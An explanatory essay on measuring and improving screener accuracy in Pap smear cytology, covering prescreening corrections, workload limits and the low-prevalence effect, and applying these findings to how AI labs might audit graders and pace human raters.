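Doing the quick read first lets the laboratory measure the quick reader's accuracy as well as the full reader's. A rereader sees only slides that someone has already passed, so the laboratory has no confirmed abnormal slides on which to check the rereader's work, whereas a prescreener sees every slide and can be checked against the abnormal ones that the full reader later finds.

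Take the same 10,000 smears and suppose the prescreener catches half of the abnormal ones, whether or not the full reader would catch them. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The prescreener finds 170 of the 340 abnormal smears that the full reader finds, and 30 of the 60 that the full reader misses.
2. The laboratory now knows of 370 abnormal smears. The full reader missed 30 of them, so the observed miss rate is 30/370, or 8.1%.
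3. The prescreener found 200 of the 370, which gives a prescreen sensitivity of 54%.
4. Dividing the observed miss rate by the prescreen sensitivity gives the corrected miss rate:

$$\frac{30/370}{200/370} = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%$$

The 370 cancels out, so the laboratory doesn't need to know how many abnormal smears there were. In effect, the 200 abnormal smears the prescreener finds are a test for the full reader, who misses 30 of them. A much worse prescreener would give the same estimate on average. One who caught only a fifth of the abnormal smears would find 80, and the full reader would miss 12 of those, which is also 15%. Finding fewer smears makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it in the laboratory's favour.

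Schenck, Ellison and Hanselaar (2003), in *Metaanalysis of the accuracy of rapid prescreening relative to full screening*, pooled six studies and found that rapid prescreening had a sensitivity of 64.9% for all abnormalities and 85.7% for high-grade ones. A laboratory that wants its miss rate for high-grade slides should therefore count only high-grade misses and correct that count with the high-grade sensitivity. Using the lower overall sensitivity would exaggerate the misses.

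Prescreening also catches more errors before they reach patients. In Brazil, Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues (2008) compared rapid prescreening, a 10% random review, and rereading negatives from higher-risk women on 6,135 smears. Prescreening found 132 errors, the risk-based review 32, and the 10% review 7. Prescreening took twice as long as the 10% review and about as long as the risk-based one. Nearly a third of the slides it flagged turned out to be normal.

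The Brazilian figures also show how misleading a 10% review can be. Routine reading had a sensitivity of 71.3%, and adding the prescreen raised it to 92.2%. Those percentages imply about 630 abnormal smears, of which routine reading missed about 180. A tenth of the negatives would have contained about 18 of the missed smears, but the review found 7. If the laboratory had multiplied those 7 by ten to estimate its misses, it would have put its sensitivity at about 87%.

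Some laboratories do the quick reading afterwards, on every slide that the screener has passed. Arbyn and Schenck, in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*, pooled 14 studies of this method. It found 4.7 times as many extra abnormal slides as a full rereading of a 10% sample, and 7.9 times as many high-grade ones. But it has the same weakness as the 10% rescreen for measuring errors, and the first reader's miss rate in the pooled studies came out at an implausible 2%.

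All Welsh laboratories were using such a review when the national screening programme began in 1999, though the time they spent on each slide varied. According to *Technological advances*, a history of the programme, at least two laboratories mixed in known abnormal slides to see whether reviewers would catch them. This also measures the reviewers' catch rate, as long as the planted slides are as hard to catch as real misses.

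### When both readers miss the same slides

The correction works only if the prescreener is as likely to catch the slides the full reader misses as the ones the full reader finds. This is doubtful because most missed slides contain few abnormal cells, and someone looking for one minute is hardly more likely to notice five small cells than someone looking for ten minutes.

Suppose that 40 of the 400 abnormal smears are too difficult for either reader to catch. The full reader finds 340 and misses 60, but only 20 of those 60 could have been caught. The prescreener catches half of the 360 easier smears, including 170 that the full reader found and 10 that the full reader missed. The corrected miss rate is now 10/180, or 5.6%, although the true rate is 15%. The laboratory would conclude that its sensitivity was 94%, which is too high by almost as much as the estimate from the 10% rescreen.

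Prescreeners and full readers probably find the same slides difficult, so a corrected miss rate is best treated as a minimum. It could be too high if prescreeners were especially good at spotting what full readers overlook, but that seems much less likely.

### The McGill study

*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* also reports one of the larger uses of the method, at the McGill University Health Center in Montreal. From November 2006 to February 2008, the laboratory prescreened 51,792 routine smears. Each screener prescreened about 20 slides a day, spending 45 to 90 seconds on each. They left no marks on the glass, and a different person did the full reading. The laboratory excluded high-risk cases, which always went to a pathologist anyway.

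*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* puts the laboratory's corrected sensitivity at 85% in the first eight months and 88% in the second. These figures are much closer to the blinded studies' results than the usual American claims were. The true figures could well be lower, because slides that both readers passed never reached a pathologist.

Individual screeners' measured sensitivity ranged from 64% to 100%. This range probably overstates the real differences between them, because some screeners read few slides (the number per person ran from 281 to 6,798). About 3% of readings at McGill were abnormal, so 281 slides would contain roughly nine abnormal ones. A screener whose true sensitivity was 85% would have nearly a one in four chance of catching all nine. The laboratory also used one correction factor for everybody, even though some screeners may have had more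 accurate prescreeners checking their work.

The researchers then asked whether a laboratory could skip the prescreen and estimate sensitivity from figures it already collects. The simplest is the share of slides that a screener calls abnormal. If two people read similar slides and one flags far fewer, that person may be missing abnormal ones. Another is the ratio of doubtful readings (ASC) to definite ones (SIL, which covers both LSIL and HSIL). The table shows how closely each figure correlated with the screeners' measured sensitivity, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

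| Sensitivity of the group | Screeners | Share called abnormal | Share called ASC-US | ASC/SIL ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (first period) | 11 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 88% (second period) | 15 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| 95% (selected from second period) | 11 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The proxies lost their value as the screeners got better. Missing many abnormal slides visibly lowers a screener's abnormal rate, but when screeners miss few, most of the remaining variation in those rates comes from personal style, such as how readily someone calls a slide doubtful.

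The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers made the 95% group by selecting 11 of the 15 screeners from the second period, which left little variation in sensitivity for any proxy to correlate with. Correlations among so few people are also imprecise. Still, the drop for the abnormal rate between the first two rows supports the same conclusion, and the explanation makes sense.

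A proxy may still help find the weakest screeners. In the first period, a cutoff at an abnormal rate of 2.3% separated every screener below 85% sensitivity from every screener above it. In the second period, the cutoff had to rise to 2.7%, and a quarter of the adequate screeners fell below it. A laboratory could use such a cutoff to decide whose work to examine first, but judging anyone by it alone would be unfair.

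### Letting a machine choose the slides

A random 10% sample leaves nine tenths of the missed abnormal slides unchecked, so several companies built machines to choose a sample that would include more of them. AHCPR, a US health research agency, reported in 1999 that the 10 to 15% of slides chosen by AutoPap should contain 70 to 80% of the abnormal slides that manual screening had missed. In the AutoPap trial, Renshaw and colleagues found that machine-guided rescreening caught 80 cases and manual rescreening caught 11. Machine-guided rescreening missed 34% of the cases it could have caught, while manual rescreening missed 73%.

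*Significant reduction in the rate of false negative cervical smears* (1997) reports a similar figure for another computer-assisted system, which raised the yield of quality-control rescreening to 5.1 times the laboratories' past results. The manual rescreening used for comparison was very poor, but it is hard to dispute that a targeted sample finds more errors.

A sample picked by a machine can't be used to estimate the total number of misses in this way, because the machine concentrates the misses in the sample and it no longer represents the rest. In the example of 10,000 smears, suppose a machine picks the most suspicious tenth of the negatives, and these contain 42 of the 60 misses. A rereader who catches 30% of them would find about 12.6, seven times as many as in a random sample. If the laboratory then multiplied by ten as before, it would conclude that it had missed 126 smears and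 that its sensitivity was 73%, which is too low. The US rule creates a milder version of this problem by mixing high-risk cases with random ones.

A laboratory can get both benefits by rereading everything in the suspicious group and a random tenth of the remainder, and then weighting the results. If group $h$ contains $N_h$ slides, and people reread $n_h$ of them and find $m_h$ misses, the estimated total is

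$$\hat{M} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{n_h}\, m_h$$

A perfect rereader would find 42 misses in the suspicious group and an average of 1.8 in the random tenth of the other slides. Multiplying the 1.8 by ten gives 18, for an estimated total of 60. An imperfect rereader would find fewer, so the laboratory also needs to estimate the share of misses the rereader catches in each group. The random sample is necessary because it is the only place to find misses that the machine also overlooked.

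### Which labels to audit

AI labs can use most of these methods to check their graders and raters. The advice that follows is an inference from the Pap smear evidence and arithmetic.

At least one Chinese screening programme has applied something like the 10% rule to AI. According to *Correlation between atypical squamous cells–cannot exclude high-grade squamous intraepithelial lesion* (2026), people there re-reviewed a random 10% of the slides that the AI classified as negative with high confidence. An AI lab's audit should likewise include the items with the highest confidence scores. It can sample risky categories more heavily, as long as it records each item's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Raters should not know which of their items are in the audit.

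The lab also has to decide beforehand what counts as a fault. If one auditor counts slightly careless answers and another counts only dangerous ones, their rates will differ as widely as those in CDC's review. If auditors record the severity of each fault, the lab doesn't have to choose a single threshold, but it will need enough serious faults in the sample to estimate their rate separately.

Flag rates are a limited substitute for an audit, though every labelling tool records them. They are meaningful only for comparing raters who receive a random share of the same work, and McGill's experience suggests that they will be least informative about a team that is already good.

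### How many labels to audit

The percentage of labels audited matters much less than the number of faults the audit is likely to find. Ten per cent of 500 labels is far too few to measure a rare fault, while ten per cent of ten million is probably more than necessary. The table uses an assumed fault rate of one in every 1,000 items passed by an AI grader.

| Aim | Items to check if auditors catch every fault | Items to check if they catch half |
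|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding at least one fault | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Estimating the fault rate to within half of its value | 15,000 | 31,000 |
| Estimating it to within a fifth | 96,000 | 192,000 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a doubling between two model versions | 23,500 per version | 47,000 per version |

The first row uses the rule that a lab needs about $3/(pc)$ items, where $p$ is the fault rate and $c$ is the share of faults auditors catch in the items they review. At a minute each, 6,000 items would take 100 hours, and finding no faults would show only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000. Measuring individual raters would take a sample this large for each one, so for rare faults a lab will usually have to rely on items with known answers instead.

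A blind design yields more information from the same amount of work. Suppose a grader judges a million items, of which 5,000 are faulty, and catches 4,000 of the faulty ones, for a miss rate of 20%. If raters check 20,000 of the items it passed, they will see about 20 faults. Raters who catch half of these will find 10, which scales up to about 500 missed faults and an estimated miss rate of only 11%.

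Now suppose the lab gives the same raters 20,000 items from the whole stream, before they can see the grader's verdicts. These items contain about 100 faults. The raters find 50, including, as before, an expected 10 that the grader missed, which gives the correct miss rate of 20%. With so few faults, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 10% to 34%, but the estimate is centred on the right value if the raters' misses are independent of the grader's. A specialist would have to confirm the faults, as the pathologist does for smears.

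### Why agreement does not reveal shared misses

Developers often report how frequently people agree with an AI's negative results. For instance, *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists* (2023) reports that cytologists agreed with 98.27% of an AI's 29,625 negative readings. The other 510 or so slides had low-grade or doubtful changes.

The 1.7% disagreement rate is a share of the slides the AI called negative, which is the first of May's two fractions. The AI called nearly 70% of all slides negative, which implies a total of about 42,000. If a fifth of all the slides were abnormal, as in the same team's larger screening projects, the AI missed about 6% of the abnormal ones. That figure excludes any abnormal slides that the cytologists also called negative. None of the disagreements involved high-grade slides, which is more reassuring, but only if the cytologists caught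 any that the AI missed.

*Performance of a Full-Coverage Cervical Cancer Screening Program* (2024) describes a very large AI-assisted programme in which reviewers rechecked 170 smears and agreed with every negative result. Even if all 170 had been negative, the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 2%. For positive smears, the audit counted two readings as agreeing if they were within two levels of each other.

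A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct for errors that the machine and the rater both miss. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 chatbot answers are faulty. An AI grader and a rater both catch 10 of these, each catches another 2 alone, and both miss the remaining 6. They agree on 996 of the 1,000 answers, or 99.6%, yet the grader missed 8 of the 20 faults, or 40%. The prescreen correction still gives too low a miss rate, 17%, because it counts only the 12 faults the rater found, of which the grader missed 2.

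More ratings from similar people or similar models would probably miss those 6 answers too. Finding them takes a check that fails for different reasons, such as running the code, looking up the cited source or having a specialist spend an hour on an answer that raters normally judge in two minutes. This is too expensive to do for every item, but a lab could do it for a random sample of the answers that both the grader and the rater passed. It would then add the faults it finds, weighted to account for the sampling, to the total before calculating either one's miss rate.

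## Limiting how much one person reviews in a day

Before 1988, some American laboratories paid screeners by the case or set them quotas of more than 200 slides a day, as the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Both practices encouraged screeners to hurry. Federal rules have since limited how many slides one person may read in a day, and regulators have had to change how they count slides because of automated screening.

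### A ceiling and a personal limit

The federal rule in the eCFR bars anyone from examining more than 100 slides in 24 hours and requires that reading 100 be spread over a workday of at least eight hours. The limit is proportionately lower for people who read for fewer hours, so someone reading for four hours may examine up to 50 slides. The count covers every laboratory where a person works. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992) requires screeners to record the slides they read for any other employer, along with their hours. Laboratories may not use the 100-slide limit as a performance target.

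The daily limit is based on expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The limit works out to 4.8 minutes per slide with no breaks.

Each screener has a personal limit below the ceiling. The technical supervisor, usually the pathologist in charge, sets it based on the 10% rescreen and how the screener's abnormal readings compare with the supervisor's own. The supervisor must reassess the limit at least every six months.

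In practice the personal limit is often a formality. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that 95 to 99% of screeners had their limit set at the maximum. This is unsurprising if the 10% rescreen finds only one of a typical screener's misses every two years, since that gives the supervisor little evidence for a lower limit. Bredt also said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own breaches. Laboratories checked that nobody had read more than 100 slides, but not how many each person had read per hour. After a breach, the laboratory had to rescreen everything the person had read that day.

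### Why a machine-assisted slide counts as half

The FDA approved the ThinPrep imager in 2003 with a limit of 200 slides a day, and FocalPoint GS in 2008 with a limit of 170. Both limits came from the manufacturers' trials. Faison (2012) explained for the FDA in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices* that the analysts took a high hourly rate from those trials and multiplied it by eight, ignoring breaks.

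Hardly anyone in the trials had screened for a full eight-hour day. According to Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, the fastest ThinPrep screener was credited with 230 slides a day but had averaged only 4.2 hours of screening, or about 120 slides. In the FocalPoint trial, none of the 12 screeners with reported data worked more than five hours. Elsheikh also calculated that at 200 slides in eight hours, handling each slide and using the computer would take 91 seconds, leaving 53 seconds to examine 22 fields of view, or 2.4 seconds per field.

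Another problem was that many laboratories counted each slide once, whether the screener had looked only at the machine's fields or had gone on to read the whole slide. Faison estimated that looking at the fields alone took 1.35 minutes and that also reading the whole slide brought the total to 6.15 minutes. At those speeds, 200 slides would take almost exactly eight hours if 22% needed a full reading, as in the ThinPrep trial, and twelve and a half hours if half did.

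In July 2010 the FDA therefore changed the count. Under FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload*, a slide read by fields only counts as 0.5, a slide read manually in full counts as 1, and a slide read both ways counts as 1.5. If $F$, $M$ and $B$ are the numbers of slides of each kind, the day's limit is

$$0.5F + M + 1.5B \leq 100$$

A screener who reads 120 slides by fields only and 26 both ways has used 99 (60 + 39) of the daily limit of 100. With the mix of slides in the ThinPrep trial, the new maximum is about 139 slides a day instead of 200. If half the slides need both readings, the maximum is 100.

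The trial times would have justified weights of about 0.3 and 1.3. The FDA rounded them up to simplify the arithmetic and make the limit safer. At the trial times, the 146 slides in the example would take 5.4 hours. Entering results and checking records, which the trials left out, would add about 1.7 hours at the 43 seconds a slide that Elsheikh allows.

Weights can also vary from person to person. After a government study timed 102 screeners, Gutierrez proposed that the imaging system calculate weights for each screener. It would start from the study's median times and update the weights using the previous two to four weeks of work. But screeners who hurried would get lighter weights and therefore a higher limit. Gutierrez suggested keeping everyone's weights within a range taken from the study, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

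### What happens when screeners speed up

In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (2010), Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked three screeners at an Indianapolis laboratory to speed up over eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, went as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and aimed for about 15% more than that for the last two. Other staff rescreened every slide. Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three screeners using FocalPoint GS. The table compares the first and last phases, counting each slide as one.

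| | ThinPrep, usual pace | ThinPrep, fastest pace | FocalPoint, usual pace | FocalPoint, fastest pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides a day | 87.8 | 118.5 | 76.7 | 114.1 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Slides read in full | 25.2% | 20.1% | 38% | 19% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% | 15.5% | 10.5% |

The individual counts in the Indianapolis paper add up to 8.6% abnormal in the last phase, not 8.3%, which makes the drop smaller but still hard to attribute to chance. Among the slides the screeners called doubtful, the share from women with high-risk HPV rose from 48% to 59%, which suggests that they had stopped flagging the milder cases, though they could also have been seeing healthier women by then. The share of abnormal slides that rescreening showed they had missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, but these figures are based on only 11 and 21 slides, so chance could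 more easily explain the rise. High-grade readings fell from 0.9% to 0.7%, a change too small to interpret with so few cases.

The interviews afterwards help explain the numbers. The researchers had told the screeners that the higher figures were expectations, not quotas, but the screeners set themselves quotas anyway, and two used timers. They stopped glancing outside the machine's fields and ignored slight changes that would normally have led them to read the whole slide. They also stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. Sometimes they couldn't remember whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. All three said they couldn't keep up the pace routinely.

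Six screeners are a small sample, and the fast phase always came last, so tiredness from the study itself may have added to the effect. The Indianapolis screeners also knew that colleagues would reread everything, which may have made them less careful. Still, two laboratories with different machines found the same pattern, and the interviews give a plausible reason for it.

The evidence at lower speeds is mixed. *Individual estimated sensitivity and workload for manual screening of SurePath gynecologic cytology* (Ellis, Renshaw and Dudding, 2012) compared 12 screeners who read slides without a machine. Estimated sensitivity was 98.3% for those reading 8 to 23 slides a day and 95.7% for those reading 23 to 35. The busier group therefore missed abnormal slides at about two and a half times the rate, although no one in it came near the federal ceiling. But the groups were made up of different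 people, and those who read fewer slides may have been naturally more careful.

Deschênes et al. (2008) found no relationship between workload and sensitivity. They also compared each screener's busiest and quietest months, which removes the differences between people, and again found no relationship. Both studies estimated sensitivity with the rapid prescreen. The months may not have differed enough in workload to show an effect, and the result provides little evidence about what happens above 100 slides.

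*Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw and Elsheikh, 2011), a review by two of the Indianapolis researchers, concluded that sensitivity begins to fall at about 30 slides a day for manual reading. With the ThinPrep imager, the better guide was the number of slides a day multiplied by the share that are abnormal. Sensitivity began to fall when this product reached about 7, which means 70 slides a day if 10% are abnormal, or 35 if 20% are. These estimates are rough because they vary widely from one screener to another, but they suggest that a person should read fewer items a day when software filters out the easy ones.

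### Lower limits than the federal one

An American Society of Cytopathology task force decided that the federal ceiling was much too high for machine-assisted reading. *American society of cytopathology workload recommendations for automated pap test screening* (Elsheikh, Austin and colleagues, 2013) recommends that a laboratory's screeners average no more than 70 slides a day by the FDA count, and that nobody spend more than seven hours a day screening Pap smears. An eight-hour shift should include two paid 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. Because the 70 is an average for the laboratory, a fast and accurate individual may exceed it (Elsheikh, 2015). Reading 80 slides by fields only and 20 both ways counts as 70. The earlier example, which counts as 99, is legal but 41% above the recommended average.

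The task force also said screeners should read at least 15% of the machine's slides in full, or twice the share that are abnormal if that is higher. This minimum guards against the shortcut the Indianapolis screeners took, which a limit on the daily total would not prevent.

Some states set their own daily ceilings. California's was 80 slides in 2010. New York's is 80 Pap smears, although a laboratory director can approve up to 96 for an experienced and accurate screener. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* proposed raising the ceiling to 100 for everyone and removing the exception. A screener who spends seven hours examining slides could then read 87 instead of 70. The state would still review each screener's personal limit every six months, or every three months during the screener's first year with a machine. The new ceiling would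 match the federal one, but the workload studies support lower limits.

For the newest machines, the laboratory again decides how much each person may review in a day. In its US instructions for the Genius digital system, Hologic (2024) tells the technical supervisor to set individual workload limits.

### Twice the code without more reversals

Higher volume does not always lower quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that reviewers have accepted. In the tenth month, output per developer reached about twice its earlier level. The added changes were larger than before, and each reviewer handled about twice as many. Yet the share of changes that developers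 later reversed and the rate of later fixes both stayed flat.

This is better evidence than it may seem, because broken code often causes visible trouble soon after release, whereas a missed smear can stay hidden for years. But someone still has to notice the fault before a change is reversed. He and colleagues also found that automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and that people increasingly approved changes without comment. Quality may have held because the software caught the errors, because AI wrote better code, or because the old reviews had been more thorough than necessary, and the study can't separate these explanations.

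Other projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people's comments per thousand lines of code fell in open-source AI projects, even on changes with no sign of AI use. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of coping with more code.

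### Pay and pace for raters

None of these studies shows how many chatbot answers or agent transcripts a rater can safely check in a day. The advice here on how an AI lab should count and pay for that work is an inference from these studies.

Raters might check an AI agent's work by reading a summary written by another model, and open the full transcript only if something looks wrong. The summary takes 4 minutes to read and the transcript another 20. At $2 an item, a rater who passes everything on the summary earns $30 an hour, while one who opens every transcript earns $5. Pay per item therefore penalises raters for opening the transcript, where they could catch what the summary left out, much as pay per case penalised a slow look at a difficult slide.

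A flat daily target does the same thing less visibly. The day's reading takes about five hours if 6 of 46 items need the full transcript, and just over seven if 12 do. In the second case, a rater with six hours can meet the target only by opening fewer transcripts or skimming them, and the manager still sees 46 completed items.

A weighted count would show the difference between the two days. If a full transcript counts as 1, the limit for six hours of reading is 18. Reading only the summary takes a fifth as long, so a lab that rounds up as the FDA did might count a summary as 0.25 and a transcript with its summary as 1.25. The first day then comes to 17.5, just under the limit, and the second to 23.5, which is over it. Transcripts vary in length far more than slides do, so the lab would probably have to weight each one by length.

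Paying by weighted points would narrow the gap in earnings but would still reward skimming. Hourly pay avoids both problems as long as managers don't attach a time target to it. Calling the target an expectation is unlikely to help, since the Indianapolis screeners turned their expectation into a quota. The lab can still record time per item to plan staffing and to find raters who work implausibly fast. It could also require raters to read the full transcript for a random share of items whose summaries look clean. This corresponds to the task force's minimum for full readings, and the random selection stops raters from meeting the minimum with the shortest transcripts.

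The limit should cover a person's whole day, but many raters work for several companies, and a lab sees only the work they do for it. The law requires Pap smear screeners to report slides they read elsewhere. A lab could ask its raters and contractors to report their outside work too, but without a similar law it would have to rely on their honesty, and raters who need the income have a reason to leave hours out.

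To set the limit, a lab could repeat the Indianapolis experiment with its own raters. It should schedule normal and faster weeks in random order, so that raters aren't always more tired in the faster weeks, and measure how many known faults they catch and how often they open the transcript. If raters catch as many faults at the faster pace, the lab has no reason to require the slower one.

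## Keeping reviewers alert when errors are rare

A daily limit gives screeners time to look at each slide, but they still find something wrong on very few. When targets become rare, people miss a larger share of them, even with unlimited time to look at each image. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% in a 2005 baggage-screening experiment, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30% (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

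### How a stricter threshold causes misses

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect a person's errors: how well they can tell targets from everything else, and how much evidence they want before reporting one. Suppose a screener gets an impression of how suspicious each slide is, on a scale where normal slides average 0 and abnormal slides average 2. Scores for each kind have a standard deviation of 1, so the two kinds overlap. The distance between the averages is the screener's sensitivity to the difference, written $d'$ ("d-prime"). The screener flags every slide that scores above a decision threshold.

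The table shows what happens if the screener raises the threshold from 1 to 1.5.

| Decision threshold | Abnormal slides missed | Normal slides flagged | Errors per 1,000 slides if 50% are abnormal | Errors per 1,000 slides if 5% are abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% | 159 | 159 |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% | 188 | 79 |

The miss rate nearly doubles and the false alarm rate falls by more than half, but the screener is no worse at telling the slides apart. Researchers can check this from the error rates with the formula

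$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

where the hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Both rows give a $d'$ of 2. Doctors use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, as Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, points out, and the hit rate depends on the threshold as well as on $d'$.

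The last two columns show why people become stricter. The higher threshold causes more total errors when half the slides are abnormal. When only 5% are abnormal, it halves total errors, although missed abnormal slides rise from 8 to 15 per 1,000. Someone trying only to be right as often as possible should therefore demand more evidence as abnormal slides become rarer, but that is a poor policy when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

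Experiments mostly fit this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people used a much stricter threshold for reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets ($d'$) showed no reliable change. The true shift in threshold is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and so miss some targets because they never look at them.

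### Tests on cytologists and radiologists

Experienced cytologists also miss more abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Karla Evans and colleagues tested working cytologists in Boston and South Wales on sets of cell photographs. In some sets half the photographs were abnormal, and in others only 2% or 5% were. Misses rose from 17% to 30% in Boston and from 27% to 42% in South Wales when abnormal images were rare. The higher figures in South Wales don't mean that its cytologists were less skilled, because the two groups saw different images and the South Wales group also had to mark where the abnormality was. The Boston group only rated each image on a four-point scale.

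Cytologists may behave differently when a patient's health depends on the answer. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this in breast screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible.

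The clinic and the laboratory differed in ways other than the number of cancers, and the radiologists knew that the second session was a study. But they presumably tried at least as hard with patients who seemed real.

The prevalence effect may partly explain why rereaders do so badly in the 10% rescreen, where abnormal slides are much rarer than in the first reading.

Individual kinds of target can be much rarer than targets as a whole. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* reports an analysis of millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Detection rose roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and players almost always missed the rarest items.

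### Bursts, probes and catch trials

Many plausible remedies have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer, showing them half the image at a time, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they hadn't looked at. Asking people to pick whichever item looked most like the target did remove the effect, but they then picked something in every image. When researchers added a second question about whether that item really was a target, the effect returned.

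Wolfe and colleagues had more success in 2007 with bursts of frequent targets. In their design, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), people searched 1,000 baggage X-rays without feedback, and 2% of the images contained a target. Among these the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images in which half had targets, and they gave feedback on every answer in these blocks. The miss rate for rare targets fell to the level for frequent ones. However, false alarms rose and $d'$, a measure of how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made people more willing to report a target.

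Researchers have also tested bursts with professionals. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners viewed five sets of bags, with many banned objects in the fourth set only. They did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe write that bursts also improved $d'$ in this study and in the one with cytologists, but that the benefit fades within a few dozen images.

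Becker and colleagues therefore tried spreading the extra targets out. Students looked for a letter T among similar Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which had a T. The researchers added 50 probe trials, which always had a T and were followed by feedback. The probes worked as well as a single burst, and false alarms stayed around 2% or lower.

In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O. When every probe had a T, they got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking suggested that this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the probes. A final experiment compared probes with and without feedback. Detection of the more frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9% across both groups, and most of the benefit seemed to come from seeing more targets. Feedback may have helped with the less frequently probed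 letter, but the evidence for that is weak.

The low false alarm rate may not hold for harder images, because hardly anyone mistakes an L for a T after looking straight at it. Chen and Howe used harder images in experiments that compared two ways of screening for breast cancer with the same workload. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved for catch trials, extra images that always contained a target. The catch trials raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

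The catch trials seemed to help with letters. With fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, people probably found more targets, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and $d'$ did not improve. At those rates, screening 1,000 healthy women would produce about 200 false alarms instead of roughly 70. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their participants were mainly students, but real mammograms, like the discs, are hard to interpret.

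### Feedback and motivation

The successful bursts included feedback, but feedback can also make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger threshold shift in experiments where people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn to expect none. Feedback after a whole block of images made no reliable difference, but all the estimates for this kind of feedback came from a single publication.

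When targets become rare, people who get no feedback may raise more false alarms rather than miss more targets. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes a letter search in which people who received feedback missed more targets when the share of displays containing a target fell from 80% to 20%. People without feedback didn't reliably miss more, but they raised more false alarms. They may have suspected that they were overlooking targets and started to accept weaker evidence. A rater who hasn't seen a serious fault for weeks might likewise start flagging trivial ones.

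Kunar and colleagues tried to change people's threshold for reporting a cancer by giving them false feedback. Students without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer added. After each block of images, the researchers told one group that it was missing about 40% of cancers, twice as many as most people. This group missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback but raised more false alarms, and its $d'$ was no better. In a second experiment, the researchers also told people that they raised too many false alarms. False alarms still went up, and misses did not reliably fall. An employer who gave false feedback would also risk making staff distrust true feedback later.

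Explaining the harm that errors cause was a more honest method and worked better. Students who read a passage about the harm caused by wrong diagnoses missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral description of breast screening, with no measurable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Each group had only 20 people, and professionals may already know how much their work matters. Still, telling raters what harm a missed fault can cause takes very little effort.

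### When most of the answers are good

Raters who check a good model's labels are always in the low-prevalence condition, because errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern in people who label data, who missed more positive items when positives were rare and raised more false alarms when positives were common. Combining several people's answers usually reduced errors, but it did not reduce misses when only 10% of items were positive, because individuals then missed more than half of the positive items. A majority vote of three independent raters misses about 22% of faults if each rater misses 30%, but about 65% if each misses 60%.

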